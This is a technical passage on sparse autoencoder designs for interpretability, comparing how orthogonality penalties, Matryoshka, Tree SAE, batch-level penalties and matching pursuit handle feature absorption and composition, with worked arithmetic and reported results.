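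Another reader quickly tested a penalty on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. The penalty made reconstruction and sparsity slightly worse, lowering the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 and raising L0 from about 17 to about 18. The reader's penalty, which differed from Till's, combined the average similarity, the average similarity of each latent to its nearest neighbour, and the largest similarity of all. With the penalty, the similarities clustered around 0.05 and 0.3. The lower cluster is close to a geometric limit, since among 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.043. Nobody in the discussion explained the upper cluster. The reader didn't check whether any pair latents had split into separate ones.

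Till also noted the main risk, which is that a strong penalty will hinder the SAE from finding two true features that are somewhat aligned. For example, if b is at 60° to a, a dictionary with orthogonal directions could use a and the part of b perpendicular to a. It would then reconstruct a token with B alone only by firing A's latent at half strength, falsely indicating that A is present. Till suggested penalising close alignment much more heavily than slight alignment, and treating a large drop in reconstruction quality as a sign that orthogonality is the wrong assumption.

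It is hard to say in advance how much of the alignment between latents is real. A commenter found that the latents of a GPT-2 Small SAE had much closer neighbours than random directions do, even when comparing the hundredth-nearest neighbour. Conjunction latents would produce that pattern, but so would a network that gives related features similar directions.

Later penalties follow Till's suggestion about close alignment. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of squared products between decoder directions to the loss of a TopK SAE. With directions of length one, a similarity of 0.71 adds 0.5 and a similarity of 0.05 adds 0.0025. Because squaring barely penalises small tilts, an SAE with too low an L0 would still mix its latents slightly. Till's penalty uses the absolute value, which rises in proportion to the tilt and can prevent it altogether if μ is large enough.

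Comparing all pairs takes a lot of compute, because 100,000 latents form 5 billion pairs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, compare directions only within chunks of the decoder, so the work grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. They report 9% more distinct features, 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 6% better removal of spurious correlations than traditional SAEs, with similar results on other tasks.

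Levinson objects that this treats all pairs of latents alike. He instead penalises latents that can be reconstructed from a few other directions. This includes a + b, but not necessarily two features that happen to be aligned.

A penalty on the decoder alone cannot distinguish the latent for A without B from a latent for A, because its decoder direction is a. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises any overlap between the encoder weights of each top-level latent and the decoder directions of the others. In the factored code, every product of one latent's encoder weights and another's decoder direction is zero. In the composite code, four of the six products are nonzero, because the conjunction latent's encoder reads both a and b, and each of the other two has a negative weight on the feature it excludes. The penalty covers only the general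 latents at the top of that design, so it wouldn't affect combinations among the narrower latents below them.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues change the reconstruction term instead. Their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from nested Russian dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and adds up the errors of several prefixes of that order:

loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖²

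Each latent has a single activation on a token, and every prefix that contains the latent uses that activation. A general latent therefore can't be active in a small prefix and inactive in a larger one.

Take three latents, with prefixes of two and three. The factored code puts A and B in the first prefix and has no error. The composite code has to leave one of its three latents out:

| Order of the latents | What the two-latent prefix misses | Added error at ρ = 0 | Added error at ρ = 0.5 |
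|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, spare | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A without B, B without A, conjunction | every joint token | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Conjunction, A without B, B without A | every token with B alone | 0.09 | 0.045 |

Even with the better order, the composite code adds error equal to 20 times the sparsity penalty it removes at ρ = 0, and 8 times at ρ = 0.5. Its loss is lower only if p_B − p_AB < λp_AB, which at λ = 0.1 requires B to be present on more than 91% of A's tokens. Similarly, a prefix of six latents can hold every colour and shape but only six of the nine combinations, so a composite prefix would miss a third of all tokens.

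This protection depends on where the prefixes end. If the latents for A, B and their conjunction all belong to the same group, every prefix contains either all three or none of them, and the SAE can again use fewer active latents by combining the features. Bussmann and colleagues' largest SAEs had 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, so more than half of the latents were in the last group. Two rare features that first appear there have no more protection than in an ordinary SAE. Prefixes can also be too narrow, since an SAE with too few latents tends to tilt them towards correlated features.

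They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. At an L0 of 40, they compare as follows with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. At larger values of L0, they reconstructed activations less accurately than the other designs, but the network's prediction loss with the reconstructed activations was comparable.

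Variants of the design support the view that the nested errors cause the improvement. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the small prefixes less weight, prediction loss improved to about the BatchTopK level, but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect.

For composition, they report that Matryoshka latents had less similar nearest neighbours. Meta-SAEs trained on the decoder directions of dictionaries with 36,864 latents explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. Absorption also affects both measures because it gives narrow latents part of a general latent's direction, so some of the improvement could come from hierarchical pairs alone.

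Their synthetic test can't settle this. It used a tree of features in which children occur only with their parents, and the SAE had exactly as many latents as features. With no spare latents, an ordinary SAE may keep independent features separate anyway. Chanin and colleagues trained one with four latents on four independent features, and it recovered all four.

Models that play chess and Othello give a harder test, since researchers know which board features to look for. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at an L0 of 150 or more. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the activation vectors, with only 512 entries, were too short for such a high L0.

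### Penalising activity across a batch

L0 and L1 add up penalties token by token, so they can be the same whether one latent covers a feature or two latents divide its tokens between them. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty calculated across tokens. For each latent, it squares the activations, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens adds 10 to the penalty, while two latents that split those tokens evenly at the same strength add 14.1 in total.

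In a batch of 10,000 tokens, with unit-length directions, the totals for A and B are:

| ρ | Factored code | Composite code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 75.6 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 44.7 |

The two codes tie when B is present on eight-ninths (89%) of A's tokens. Neither this threshold nor the 91% threshold for the nested dictionary depends on how common the features are. Under description length, the threshold is lower and falls as the features get rarer.

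This penalty would also push unrelated features into one latent if it were applied to every pair. Jin and colleagues therefore apply it only to each latent and the latent with the nearest decoder direction, and multiply it by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions. The penalty is then zero for the factored code, while the multiplier is 0.5 for a conjunction latent and one of its parts. This makes it an orthogonality penalty that grows with the latents' activity, so it acts more strongly on frequent combinations than Till's does. It carries the same risk for true features that are aligned.

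Their proof covers only hierarchical pairs, in which one feature (the child) never occurs without the other (the parent). It also requires the parent's activity on its own to be large compared with what the child adds. On an SAE with 65,536 latents, this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction. For independent pairs, the argument for the method relies on arithmetic like that in the table.

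### Sending the child only when its parent is present

Description length allows another remedy, which changes how the sender codes the latents. In the example that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, feature A is "animal" and feature B is "bird", so B never occurs without A. An ordinary SAE will tend to learn "bird" and "animal that isn't a bird", which never fire together. The alternative is to send "animal" on every token, and to send "bird" only if "animal" is on. The cost is then

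H(p_A) + p_A·H(p_B|A)

where p_B|A is the share of animal tokens that mention a bird. If animals occur on 10% of tokens and birds on 5%, the codes compare as follows:

| Code | Bits per token | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", each sent on every token | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| "Animal that isn't a bird" and "bird" | 0.573 | 0.10 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is on | 0.569 | 0.15 |

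The last code is as short as a lossless code can be, because its length equals the joint entropy of the two features. When "animal" is off, "bird" must be off too, so its state takes no bits. When "animal" is on, for a share p_A of tokens, the state of "bird" takes H(p_B|A) bits. Adding these to the bits for "animal" gives the joint entropy. The exclusive code, H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B), is longer because it doesn't use the fact that its two latents never fire together. The difference is only 0.004 bits here, but it grows to 0.12 if animals occur on half of all tokens and birds on a quarter.

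Ayonrinde and colleagues give the L0 of the parent-child code as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.6 in this example. The "bird" latent fires on a share p_B of all tokens, so the correct value is p_A + p_B, or 0.15. This correction doesn't change their conclusion that L0 always favours the exclusive latents, while description length with parent-child coding never does.

For the original A and B, where each can occur alone, this coding does not guarantee that separate latents are favoured. A tree could place "B with A" under A, but it would need another latent for B without A. This tree takes 0.952 bits per token when the features are independent, compared with 0.938 for the factored code. At a correlation of 0.5 it takes 0.833 bits, less than the factored code (0.938) or the composite code (0.837), but it divides B between two latents.

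### Building the tree into the SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the parent-child rule into the encoder. Each latent below the top layer has an assigned parent, and its activation is set to zero whenever the parent is off. The loss adds up the errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

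Under this rule, absorption within the tree doesn't reduce L0. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can fire only when its parent does, so a token with "short" always activates two latents. A conjunction latent placed under A also needs A's latent to fire, so a joint token again has an L0 of two. But the rule doesn't apply to latents at the root, which have no parent. If all three latents of the composite code are there, only the layered loss can discourage the code.

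Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both were much better than TopK. On composition, measured by the similarity of nearest neighbours, Tree SAEs were far better than TopK but slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs, though they were clearly better than Matryoshka SAEs with only about 6,000 latents. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the other two, so layered losses don't have to reduce accuracy. Their main drawback is that more latents never fire. Without reassignment, 8% of the latents in one layer of a four-layer tree stayed inactive.

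Their analysis also shows that researchers can easily mistake co-occurrence for hierarchy. One latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of tokens, so many narrower latents fired only when it did. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", which overlapped only with the time latent's weak activations. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

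### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit changes the encoder but not the loss. It picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), the encoder takes at most T of these steps, and after each one the remainder is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. The method is meant for features that are orthogonal across the levels of a hierarchy but may be similar within a level. A uniform orthogonality penalty would discourage that similarity.

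The procedure makes the composite code easier to use because the code no longer needs negative encoder weights to switch off the latents for A and B. Suppose the dictionary has unit-length directions along a, b and a + b. On a token with both A and B, their fits are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the encoder picks the conjunction latent and finishes in one step. On a token with A alone, the fits are 1, 0 and 0.71, so it picks the latent for A.

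If the strengths differ, the greedy choice can be a poor one. At strengths 1 and 0.5, the conjunction latent still fits best, with an activation of 1.06, but it leaves a residual of 0.25 along a and −0.25 along b. If activations can't be negative, the −0.25 remains as a squared error of 0.0625. A factored dictionary would reconstruct the token exactly in two steps.

The experimental results are mixed. Cao and colleagues note that matching pursuit recovered the hierarchy in synthetic data arranged as a tree, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct it. In their own GPT-2 tests, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of all the designs but was worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents were more similar to one another. This is what the arithmetic predicts for an encoder that can easily use overlapping directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*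 (2025) also found that matching pursuit reconstructed activations from the image model DINOv2 well. Its error kept falling as the encoder took more steps, while the error of ReLU designs levelled off.

### Latents outside the sparsity limit

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, in its main version, exempts a small core of latents from the limit on how many can be active. To find the core, it trains a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly, each time keeping the latents that contribute most to the network's next-token loss and freezing their encoder weights for the next round. Seven rounds on Gemma-2-2b left a core of 197 latents. If A and B are both in the core, firing both uses none of the limit, so a conjunction latent has no sparsity advantage over separate ones.

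The selection step doesn't favour separate latents, though. It scores each latent by its activation times the gradient of the loss along its direction. On a joint token, the conjunction latent's score is the sum of the scores A and B would have had, so it can easily rank above both.

The resulting SAEs improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs most clearly in absorption, but automatically written descriptions of their latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0 values. A version that counted the core towards the limit showed similar trends, so exempting the core probably doesn't explain the gains. The experiments did not measure composition. Freezing could even preserve a combination, because a core latent whose encoder already responds to a + b will keep doing so in every later round.
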